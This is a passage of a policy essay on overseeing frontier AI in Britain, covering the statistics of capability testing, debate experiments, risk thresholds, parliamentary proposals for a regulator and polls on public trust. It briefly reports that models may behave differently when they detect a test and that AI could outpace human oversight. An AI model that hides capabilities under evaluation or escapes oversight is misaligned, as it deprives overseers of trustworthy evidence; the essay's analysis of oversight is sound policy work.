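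The evidence for the pattern is thin. Rost devised the framework, chose the cases and gave all 36 ratings alone, and also directs an organisation that studies this problem. Rost marks three ratings as borderline, presents the results as hypotheses and asks for independent raters to repeat the exercise. A more serious problem is that the most capable systems also have the youngest and weakest institutions. If nuclear inspection is excluded because it serves only as an analogy, the counts of strained or failing ratings, from the least capable systems to the most capable, are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. Without the developers' commitments, they are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which shows little trend. American medical devices do best, probably because their regulator has long experience and the power to recall products.

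### What a test can prove

A single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as writing a working recipe for a nerve agent. Failures prove much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better question, more time or an additional tool.

Suppose testers try 300 times to get a dangerous answer from the model and fail every time. If such attempts succeeded 1 per cent of the time, the testers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.99³⁰⁰). They can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, but even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 dangerous answers in a million similar attempts. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit falls to about 0.03 per cent, or 300 dangerous answers in a million. These limits apply only to questions like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for different ones.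 A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and an attacker cannot change uranium by wording a question well. But inspectors have missed secret facilities, as they did in Iraq, so the difference is one of degree.

Tests that fail to find a dangerous capability are still some evidence that a model lacks it. A model that cannot do the simple steps of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the whole task, at least without new tools. The evidence is stronger when several teams using different methods try hard to elicit the capability and fail. An honest institute would therefore report how hard it tried and what it left untested, and would not certify a model as safe.

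### Whether overseers must match what they oversee

Rost believes that inspectors of an AI system's abilities must be as capable as those they inspect, while inspectors of physical materials need not be. On this view, non-experts cannot rely on Goldman's signs to judge the most advanced systems. No community of equally capable experts exists to cross-examine such a system, and its track record comes largely from tests that may not predict how it performs in ordinary use.

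That argument applies to a model that people consult as an expert, but it is weaker against the human testers. AISI, the developers and university scientists can still criticise one another, and a legislator can still look at their interests and past accuracy. Models from different companies could also be used to check each other, but they are trained on much of the same text and may share the same errors. If they do, their agreement would be as weak as evidence as a follower's.

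Checking is also often easier than doing. Finding two large prime numbers from their product can be practically impossible, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes a moment. Goldman's patient could not have chosen her medicine but knows that it worked. An overseer can check a stronger system in cases like these, where the overseer can recognise a good result and the system cannot fake one. It could not check a forty-year plan for the economy this way, because nobody could tell in time whether the plan was good.

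Some experiments suggest that non-experts can judge a question better after hearing rivals argue about it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. This supports Goldman's view that a layperson can learn from the quality of replies, and indirectly gives some support to Pamuk's court. But the judges would have understood the story easily if they had been able to read it, so the result may not extend to subjects they could not follow. It also may not extend to models much more capable than those of 2024.

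To settle the question, researchers would have to test judges who understand progressively less than the experts. They could give scientists from neighbouring fields, university graduates and schoolchildren the same technical disputes, all with answers that specialists already know. Some judges would work alone, and others would have help from rival experts, technical staff or a record of each expert's past accuracy. If the assisted judges stayed accurate as the gap in understanding grew, overseers would not need to understand as much as those they oversee. If their accuracy fell towards chance whatever help they had, Rost would be right about disputes of that kind. The experiment could not include questions beyond every human expert, because nobody could mark the answers, so researchers could only extend the trend from questions that people can answer.

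## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

An overseer who fully understood a test result would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose AISI finds that a new model slightly raises the chance that an amateur could make a nerve agent, but also helps hospitals spot cancers earlier. Chemists can estimate the danger and doctors the benefit, but no measurement shows whether the benefit outweighs the danger.

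Under all three main views, experts should measure the risk. The views differ on who should then decide how much risk is acceptable, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can fully separate measuring risk from judging it.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

The standard account of the division comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. Regulators had faced accusations of bending the science on substances such as saccharin and formaldehyde to fit their policies. The committee therefore distinguished risk assessment, which estimates a danger, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. For a solvent in drinking water, assessment would have four steps:

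1. *Hazard identification.* Scientists ask whether the solvent can cause cancer at all.
2. *Dose and response.* They estimate how the risk rises with the amount a person swallows.
3. *Exposure.* They measure how much of it people actually drink.
4. *Risk characterisation.* They combine these results into an estimate, such as three extra cancers in every million people.

A risk manager then asks whether three cancers in a million are too many, given what it would cost to filter the water.

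Congress had asked whether a separate body should do the assessments. The committee advised against it because assessors cut off from the decision might answer questions that nobody needed answered. The European Union did the opposite after the mad cow disease crisis. In 2002 it created the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks and left managing them to the Commission and the member states, which may also consider other legitimate factors, such as cost.

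The licensing of the weedkiller glyphosate shows how the European system works. In July 2023 the Authority reported that it had found no critical areas of concern, though it listed some gaps in the data. The member states voted twice but could not agree to renew or refuse the licence. The decision then fell to the Commission, which renewed the licence for ten years. Opponents could tell which institution had judged the science and which had made the choice. However, the Commission's decision was hard to trace to any voter, because the elected governments had failed to agree on one.

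### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner had already challenged this division in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how sure to be therefore involves a value judgement, even if the scientist doesn't think of it as one.

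Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability, such as a 5 per cent chance that a vaccine contains live virus, and let others decide whether that is low enough for children or for pets. This is good advice, but Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 5 per cent has still accepted that 5 per cent is the right figure.

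Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and showed how early in the work such choices arise. One of her cases was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers in 1978, and others examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990. Their tumour counts differed because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts them all as healthy. The pathologist has to make this choice, because a minister will see only the final count.

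Douglas held that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but may never serve as evidence themselves. For example, a pathologist may lean towards caution on a doubtful slide because missing a cancer risk would be worse than a false alarm, but she may not call a plainly healthy slide a tumour because she dislikes the chemical industry.

Food regulators have disagreed in a similar way about titanium dioxide, a white colouring. In 2021 the European authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned it from food the next year. British advisers reviewed largely the same studies and thought the evidence did not support that conclusion, and the additive stayed legal in Great Britain. The two sides differed partly over the quality of particular studies, but also over whether doubt about safety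 is enough to act on, which is not a question of chemistry.

### One test with different cut-offs

The same choice arises in AI testing whenever an institute turns a score into a warning. Suppose an institute tests 200 versions of AI models, 20 of which are dangerous, on 50 dangerous tasks each. It issues a warning about any version that completes at least a set number of the tasks. A low cut-off produces more false alarms, which delay useful products, while a high one misses more dangerous models.

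| Tasks completed before a warning | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total harm if a miss is as bad as 1 false alarm | If it is as bad as 10 | If it is as bad as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 100 | 190 |
| 20 | 30 | 3 | 33 | 60 | 330 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 105 | 1,005 |

The test results are the same in every column, but the best cut-off differs. It is 30 tasks if a missed danger is considered no worse than a false alarm, 20 if it is considered ten times as bad, and 10 if it is considered a hundred times as bad. A cut-off of 20 is best whenever a miss is considered between about 4 and 30 times as bad, so ministers only have to agree roughly on how much worse a miss is. Testers have no special knowledge of that.

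An institute can therefore leave much of the judgement to elected leaders by publishing its estimated error rates for several cut-offs instead of a single verdict. These estimates would be rough, since nobody knows exactly how many real models are dangerous. Douglas's objection still applies to earlier choices, such as whether a half-correct recipe counts as a completed task. Testers could handle these by following a general instruction from ministers, recording the doubtful cases and showing how the result would change if they had decided them the other way. The American committee of 1983 similarly recommended that agencies write down in advance how their scientists should deal with gaps in the evidence.

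AISI recently had to describe a risk it could not measure. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read out parts of a letter from AISI to a committee of senior MPs. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that AISI warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but called this belief highly uncertain. AISI stated its doubt and left the decision to the prime minister, as Jeffrey would have wished. But the passages Burnham read gave no probability, and "could" covers both a 5 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance, which might justify very different policies.

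The letter's implications also depend on who bears the burden of proof. AISI wrote that no reliable evidence shows existing safety methods to be sufficient for much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. That lack of evidence is a reason to stop developers if they must show that a system is safe before they build it, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine, but only a reason for more research if the government must first show that the system is dangerous. AISI also warned that signs of AI improving itself without people might appear only after the process had begun, so waiting for proof is also risky.

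### The Commons committee's plan

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), eleven British MPs from three parties argued that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits.

The inquiry had opened five weeks earlier. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's announcement, describes a first hearing at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put that evidence to current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law reports that each company has its own threshold for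 what is unsafe and judges whether its own models meet it.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, and put first the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The regulator would be able to:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit a release
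- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

These powers would apply while a company was still developing a system. A significant change in the system's abilities or safeguards would lead to a new assessment. The committee also thought companies and the public should know who sets each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

Separating the regulator from AISI has advantages. An institute that could also ban models might hesitate to report a weakness it had missed before release, because that would mean admitting it should have banned the model. Staff who had already decided on a ban might also look harder for evidence to support it. But the 1983 committee's worry also applies. If AISI does not know what the regulator needs to decide, it may run the wrong tests. Few people can do this work, and a regulator that could not hire them would have to repeat what AISI or the developer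 told it, adding little independent judgement.

Others in Westminster would combine the roles. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making AISI the regulator because it already has the expertise. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that this body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they object that one body for every sector might not know enough about how hospitals or law firms use AI. On the question of acceptable risk, the more serious problem is that an unelected regulator would set the limits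 it enforces, and so make the choices about values that Majone and Tucker reserve for elected leaders.

Sobel has also introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", which would let Parliament itself set the acceptable risk for one class of systems at zero. Mondaq quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or displace human authorities. Even a complete ban would leave experts with Rudner's problem, because somebody would have to decide how much evidence of that ability is enough to make a model illegal, and most developers would dispute that decision.

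### What ministers have said so far

Governments normally reply to a Commons committee within two months, so the reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. The government's reply to a different committee in January 2025 is a reason not to expect too much from this one. In that reply, the government agreed with the committee that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult shortly on binding rules and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). AISI still had no statutory footing when *Guardrails for growth* was published.

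In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he told developers not to release a system if they could not "adequately control the risks", ITPro reports. Without a legal standard, each developer must decide for itself what counts as adequate control.

Ministers have rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords to let the Secretary of State order, as a last resort, the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services or human life. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because other countries would still develop the systems and people could still misuse them. That is a good reason not to rely on a shutdown alone, but a weaker reason to reject the power, since an order would still stop a data centre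 in Britain whatever happened abroad. The Commons committee would give the power to a regulator rather than a politician, so the government could accept its proposal while still rejecting the one from the Lords.

Burnham accepts at least the first part of the committee's plan. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" and announces a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a regulator that could make them. AISI is also to publish proposals for new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Ministers would have to examine these closely, because even a general standard, such as that people must be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, will be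 tested against a specific cut-off that AISI will probably have chosen.

### Who sets the limit, who checks and who can stop a release

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in 2026 | Each developer | AISI, if the developer agrees | The developer |
| Commons committee's plan | Ministers, answering to Parliament | AISI and independent evaluators | A separate regulator |
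| Human rights committee's plan | A single AI regulator | The same regulator | The same regulator |
| European Union | The AI Act in general terms, and each developer in detail | The AI Office | The Commission |
| Illinois | Each developer, within the duties in the law | An outside auditor | The developer |
| California | Each developer, within the duties in the law | Auditors whom the state registers | The developer |
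| White House accord | Each company | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | The company |
| OpenAI's plan for the United States | Each developer, within the duties in the law | CAISI and assessors it certifies | The developer |

The EU has the strongest existing power to stop a release, but developers help set the limit on acceptable risk. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but does not state how much risk is too much. Under the code of practice that most large developers have signed, each company defines its own levels of risk, explains which it considers acceptable and justifies the choice to the AI Office. The Office can object, and the Commission, to which it belongs, can order a model off the market.

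American states rely more on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large developers. California's register is meant to make auditors easier to check by having them enrol with the state and letting people report misconduct. A register can help a company or court avoid a dishonest auditor, but it does not change who hires and pays the auditor, which was the main weakness researchers corrected in Gujarat.

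An honest audit can also miss the main question, which is whether the developer's risk limit is reasonable. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that completes 40 of the 50 dangerous tasks, and another sets its limit at 20. Both build models that complete 35. If both release their models, the first passes its audit and the second fails, because the auditor checks only whether each company followed its own rule.

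The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness and no legal force. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. A company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That would put an elected leader in control, but voters cannot tell whether he is applying a limit on risk unless it is published.

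OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a more detailed American proposal. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI before release, hire outside auditors every year, and publish what CAISI found and how they responded. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. OpenAI argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. But if the law sets no limit on risk and the developer makes the final decision, the developer decides how much risk the public will bear. OpenAI may have since moved somewhat from this position. In September it supported mandatory national rules that would cover when AI development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

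OpenAI's plan also sets a deadline for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for lack of staff or computers for example, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that an underfunded CAISI would let dangerous models through more often, and Congress decides how much money CAISI gets. A law that kept each model off the market until its evaluation was complete would hold back safe models more often. Choosing between these rules means weighing false alarms against missed dangers, even though the choice looks procedural.

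### Measuring, setting the limit and ordering a halt

Tucker's tests for delegation give different answers for measuring risks, setting limits and stopping a model.

Measuring risk meets most of these criteria. Parliament can specify the goal, for instance by asking AISI to find most of the faults that an outside team plants. Hardly anyone wants inaccurate measurements, but a minister who has promised investment may be tempted to soften an awkward result. Outside scientists can repeat many of the tests. The remaining difficulty, which Douglas identified, is that testers constantly make small value judgments. If testers published these judgments, ministers could correct them without changing the results.

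Setting the limit on risk fails Tucker's tests for delegating a task to an independent body. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, so public preferences are hardly settled. The choice also divides gains and losses between people. A strict limit might deprive a small business of a cheap AI assistant, while a loose one might expose everyone to a rare disaster. Ministers could weaken a limit under pressure from industry, which is a real commitment problem, but Tucker requires a task to pass all his tests. Parliament could instead reduce the temptation by requiring ministers to publish any change to the limit, with reasons, before it took effect.

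Experts could still turn the limit into tests. Ministers might decide that no public model may give an amateur substantial help with a weapon that could kill thousands, and that missing such a model is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. AISI would then choose the tasks and the cut-off that best fit that instruction, as the Bank of England chooses an interest rate to meet the government's inflation target.

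The power to order a halt is the hardest to classify. Stopping a popular product causes complaints at once, while the disaster it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway, so politicians have a strong motive to hesitate, which is Majone's case for delegation. If ministers have already set the limit, the regulator only has to decide whether a model has crossed it. But Tucker also asks whether the agency's instruments can be expected to work, which here depends on the model. A regulator could make a company suspend a service to British customers, but it could do little once people have downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run themselves. The committee noted that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

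A halt can also greatly affect people who had nothing to do with the breach. If thousands of firms and several hospitals used the model, switching it off might do more harm than the weakness. A regulator should therefore be able to stop a model quickly for perhaps two weeks, while elected leaders keep an open procedure for overriding the halt. If a model posed a danger that no existing limit covered, the regulator could use the same short halt, but ministers would have to decide what happened afterwards.

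| Task | Independence with accountability | Control by elected leaders | Fair and open procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the risk | A protected institute, which reports to Parliament | Experts whom ministers can direct and replace | An institute that publishes its methods and lets others challenge them |
| Setting the limit | Ministers or Parliament | Ministers or Parliament, free to change it after an election | Elected leaders, after a public hearing and with published reasons |
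| Ordering a halt | A regulator, subject to an open override | A minister, or an official whom a minister can dismiss | A regulator that gives reasons and allows a quick appeal |

People could disagree about each column. Pettit might want the limit set by a commission like the one he proposed for criminal sentencing. Roberts would object, at least in the United States, to a regulator that a president could not dismiss, but someone who shares his view could accept a protected institute that only measured and advised. On that view, the Lords' proposal for a shutdown power was better than the Commons committee's, because voters would know which minister to blame if the power went unused.

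## Whether the public accepts expert bodies

If a regulator switched off an AI model that millions of people used, it would need most of them to accept the decision. Their acceptance would depend on their beliefs, so it could not show that the regulator's power was rightful. It still matters in practice, because a government can easily weaken or abolish a body that the public resents.

### Support for decisions by experts

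Before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the politician Michael Gove claimed that people in Britain had "had enough of experts". *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) examined attitudes to experts in nine European democracies and found that technocratic attitudes, which favour decisions by experts over decisions by party politicians, were widespread. These attitudes overlapped with populist ones but were distinct from them.

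International surveys commonly ask whether it would be good to have "experts, not government, make decisions" about what is best for the country. In 2015, 83 per cent of people in Poland and 84 per cent in Romania said yes, according to LSE (2016), a London School of Economics blog. Support in Cyprus had risen from under 30 per cent in 2008 to about 54 per cent, and more than half of Americans were also in favour.

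These figures are weak evidence about central banks or regulators because the question describes experts replacing the government, with no mandate, parliamentary hearings or override. As LSE points out, people may also understand "unelected experts" differently. Some may want anyone but the current politicians. *Why do people like technocrats* traces support for technocrats partly to a belief that politicians who want re-election give in too easily to particular interests. Majone made much the same complaint, but a person can share it without wanting any specific agency to have more power.

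### Who decides and who wins

To find out whether acceptance depends on who decides, researchers have to change the decision-maker and keep everything else the same. Political scientists in Sweden did this in 28 experiments, mostly with high school students. In one, 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's central station said whether they wanted schools to ban religious symbols. They then read that either local officials with expert knowledge or voters in a referendum had decided for or against a ban, and rated how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision" on a seven-point scale.

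In other experiments, researchers gave school classes real money, equivalent to about $290 on average, which each class could either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. They varied how the class decided. In one version, the researchers forced a second vote after the side they favoured had lost the first.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Gain from the more open or fairer procedure | Gain from getting the preferred outcome |
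|---|---|---|---|
| Voters instead of experts decide on religious symbols | 312 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Experts let students discuss the choice before deciding | 118 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Organisers respect the first vote instead of forcing another | 210 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Voters instead of councillors decide on a ban on begging | 1,001 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The gains are in points on the seven-point scale, and both 0.1 figures could easily be due to chance. Getting the preferred outcome mattered more than the procedure in all four cases. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives made the decision. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support* draws the same conclusion from the Swedish work. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two experiments on the general population in which people also found a decision much more acceptable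 if they got the outcome they wanted.

The outcome also affected people's opinion of the procedure. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, those who got what they wanted thought the procedure was fairer. A company that calls a regulator unfair after losing a case may therefore be reacting partly to the loss.

These experiments concerned issues on which people already had opinions. Few people prefer one answer over another on whether a solvent causes cancer, so the outcome may matter less in technical cases, at least until a decision hurts their interests. The Swedish researchers also accept that fair procedures may build trust over many years, which an experiment about a single decision cannot detect.

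### A test with the European Medicines Agency

In November 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Rimkutė and Mazepus (2023), in *A widening authority–legitimacy gap in EU regulatory governance*, asked Dutch local councillors about the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU. They invited 7,649 councillors, and 812 took part. Every participant read that a new pandemic had begun and that the agency had approved a vaccine. The researchers assigned them at random to four versions of the story:

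| What else the councillors read | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.99 |
| The agency relied on scientific committees and leading medical experts | 5.93 |
| The same, but national politicians advised against the vaccine | 6.03 |
| The same, but most local residents distrusted the agency's assessment | 6.19 |

The rating combined four questions about whether the agency had the right to approve vaccines and whether the councillor would support, encourage and help with vaccination. None of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant. A big effect is also unlikely, because the study was large and its results are consistent with the politicians' opposition lowering the rating by at most about 0.2 points. Rimkutė and Mazepus concluded that opposition at home did not undermine the agency's scientific authority among these councillors.

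However, the councillors already strongly supported vaccination, scoring an average of 6.37 out of 7, so most of them probably liked the agency's decision. The Swedish experiments suggest that councillors who liked it would accept it whoever objected. A harder test would be for the agency to reject a vaccine that the councillors wanted. Only about half of those who answered a comprehension question got it right, though the results were similar when the researchers left the others out. Local politicians may also think about agencies differently from the people who elect them.

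Explaining an agency's expertise may raise its perceived legitimacy more when people know less about the agency. Rimkutė and Mazepus's *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* reports an experiment with Dutch citizens in which expertise increased the perceived legitimacy of the European Food Safety Authority and a bad reputation reduced it. The medicines agency had been in the news throughout the pandemic, so the councillors may have learned nothing new from a paragraph about its scientists.

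### Whether openness helps

*Does transparency generate legitimacy* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) compared open meetings with decisions behind closed doors. It found that giving careful reasons after a closed meeting could substantially increase people's acceptance of how officials had decided. Full openness increased acceptance more than this only if people saw something close to ideal debate, with respectful and rational argument. The published version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, used short descriptions of decisions in schools. It called the idea of a simple positive link between openness and legitimacy naive, although supporters of open government often expect people to accept decisions more readily if they can watch officials make them.

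This suggests that an expert body can keep its meetings private and still gain acceptance by explaining its decisions well. It fits the Bank of England's choice to publish members' prepared statements but not their debates. But parents usually know enough about a school to judge the reasons it gives for a decision, while readers of an AISI summary might be unable to check its reasons because the evidence could be secret.

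An expert body may also lose acceptance if someone else reveals information it withheld. In a thesis on information from a city council, Mackeviciute found that releasing the information voluntarily did not improve people's opinion of a decision, but a leak made them more likely to think the procedure unfair and the council untrustworthy. If the same is true of testing institutes, publishing a finding early would protect an institute's reputation without noticeably improving it.

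### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Polls on AI often use the word "independent" without saying whether they mean independent of ministers, of the companies, or of both.

British polls mostly contrast regulators with companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents. More than 75 per cent of them wanted "government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone" to oversee AI safety, according to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI*. That answer groups government with independent regulators, the two arrangements on which Roberts and Majone disagree. In a later poll by the institute, 89 per cent supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, as CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports. Hersey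 (2025) describes the alternative as letting companies regulate themselves, so that poll is also little evidence of what people think about control by ministers. In an older survey, the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), 41 per cent said an independent regulator should be responsible for making sure that AI is used safely, which was the most common answer.

American polls differ even more in what they ask. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) covers 1,690 adults. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey by an organisation that wants independent experts to have a larger role in oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for RAND, a research organisation. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* describes a survey by Anthropic.

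| Poll | What it asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety | Government 49%, companies 15% |
| Verasight | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14% |
| Fathom | Whom people trust to ensure AI guardrails | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
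| Sargent and colleagues | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above" came first; most who chose a form of oversight picked a public-private or multinational partnership |
| Anthropic, as Futurum Group reports | Whether people trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% do |

Trust in companies is 61 per cent in one poll and 15 per cent in another. People may think a company can build good safeguards but not want it to decide how the technology develops. The two polls may also have offered different answer choices or surveyed different groups of people, so the gap does not show that trust collapsed.

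Verasight also found that 89 per cent of Americans would require independent third parties to review the most powerful models, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. But an auditor the developer chose and paid would count as a third party, and that arrangement produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. In the same poll, 81 per cent wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky system. Probably few of them considered whether an official or a minister would give the order.

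In Fathom's poll, which comes closest to comparing experts with politicians, independent experts came out 34 percentage points ahead of elected officials. But the term "independent experts" doesn't refer to a particular body with a budget, the power to ban things or a record of mistakes. People might trust these experts less if they ran a regulator that had just withdrawn a popular product.

Support can also weaken when people are asked about a trade-off. Fathom found that 83 per cent of Americans favoured slowing the development of human-level AI until people understood its risks better. When asked to choose between international coordination and the United States keeping full control of its AI, only 49 per cent chose coordination, while 41 per cent chose US control.

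Trust in potential overseers also varies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans differed by party on whether scientists working on AI would keep the public's interests in mind, although they were not polarised about AI itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people in Southeast Asia trust their governments to regulate AI more than people in Europe and North America do. An oversight design that the public accepts in Singapore may therefore meet more suspicion in Britain.

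A better poll would describe a specific conflict. It might say that a government institute has found a new model unsafe, that the responsible minister disagrees, and that the law lets either the minister or the institute decide. Half the respondents could read the same question with a company in the minister's place. Comparing the answers would show whether people want independence from ministers, from companies, or from both.

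### What acceptance means for the three views

In the Swedish experiments, moving a decision from politicians to experts rarely reduced acceptance, which is somewhat reassuring for defenders of independence with accountability. But people more readily accepted outcomes they personally wanted, which may differ from the results a legislature asked for. A central bank that raises interest rates to meet its inflation target may be doing its job well and still anger people with mortgages. Independent bodies exist partly to make such decisions, so they will often need the public to accept outcomes it dislikes.

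Supporters of control by elected leaders cannot assume that people will accept an unpopular decision more easily because a politician made it. But the experiments used short questionnaires about one decision, so they cannot test Mair's warning about voters shut out of decisions for decades.

Evidence is mixed on whether fair and open procedures make the public more likely to accept expert bodies. Letting people speak did little to increase acceptance, while giving good reasons increased it and visible bias reduced it. The losing side is likely to think worse of a regulator's procedures even when they are perfectly fair.

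### An experiment on secret findings

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people accept an AI evaluation institute that keeps some of its findings secret. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* may come closest. It describes an experiment in Slovakia and Finland that varied how independent of politicians the European Food Safety Authority appeared to be.

Researchers could start by asking people whether they use a particular AI assistant and want it to stay available. Each person would then read one of 12 versions of a story about an institute that had tested it. The versions would combine three differences:

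- The institute either clears the assistant or finds it too dangerous to use.
- A minister can overrule the institute, or the law prevents this.
- The institute publishes its full report, publishes its conclusions with reasons for withholding the rest, or says only that the details are secret.

Participants would each rate, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to accept the finding. With about 1,700 participants, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between any two kinds of disclosure. A month later, they could contact the participants again and tell half of them that a leak showed the secret part was more alarming than the summary.

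If people accepted a partly secret report as readily as a full one, institutes could withhold dangerous details with little risk. An institute that softened its summaries would be risking its reputation, however, if acceptance collapsed after a leak of the full report. High acceptance would not by itself justify secrecy, because people might trust a misleading summary as much as an honest one until somebody revealed the difference.
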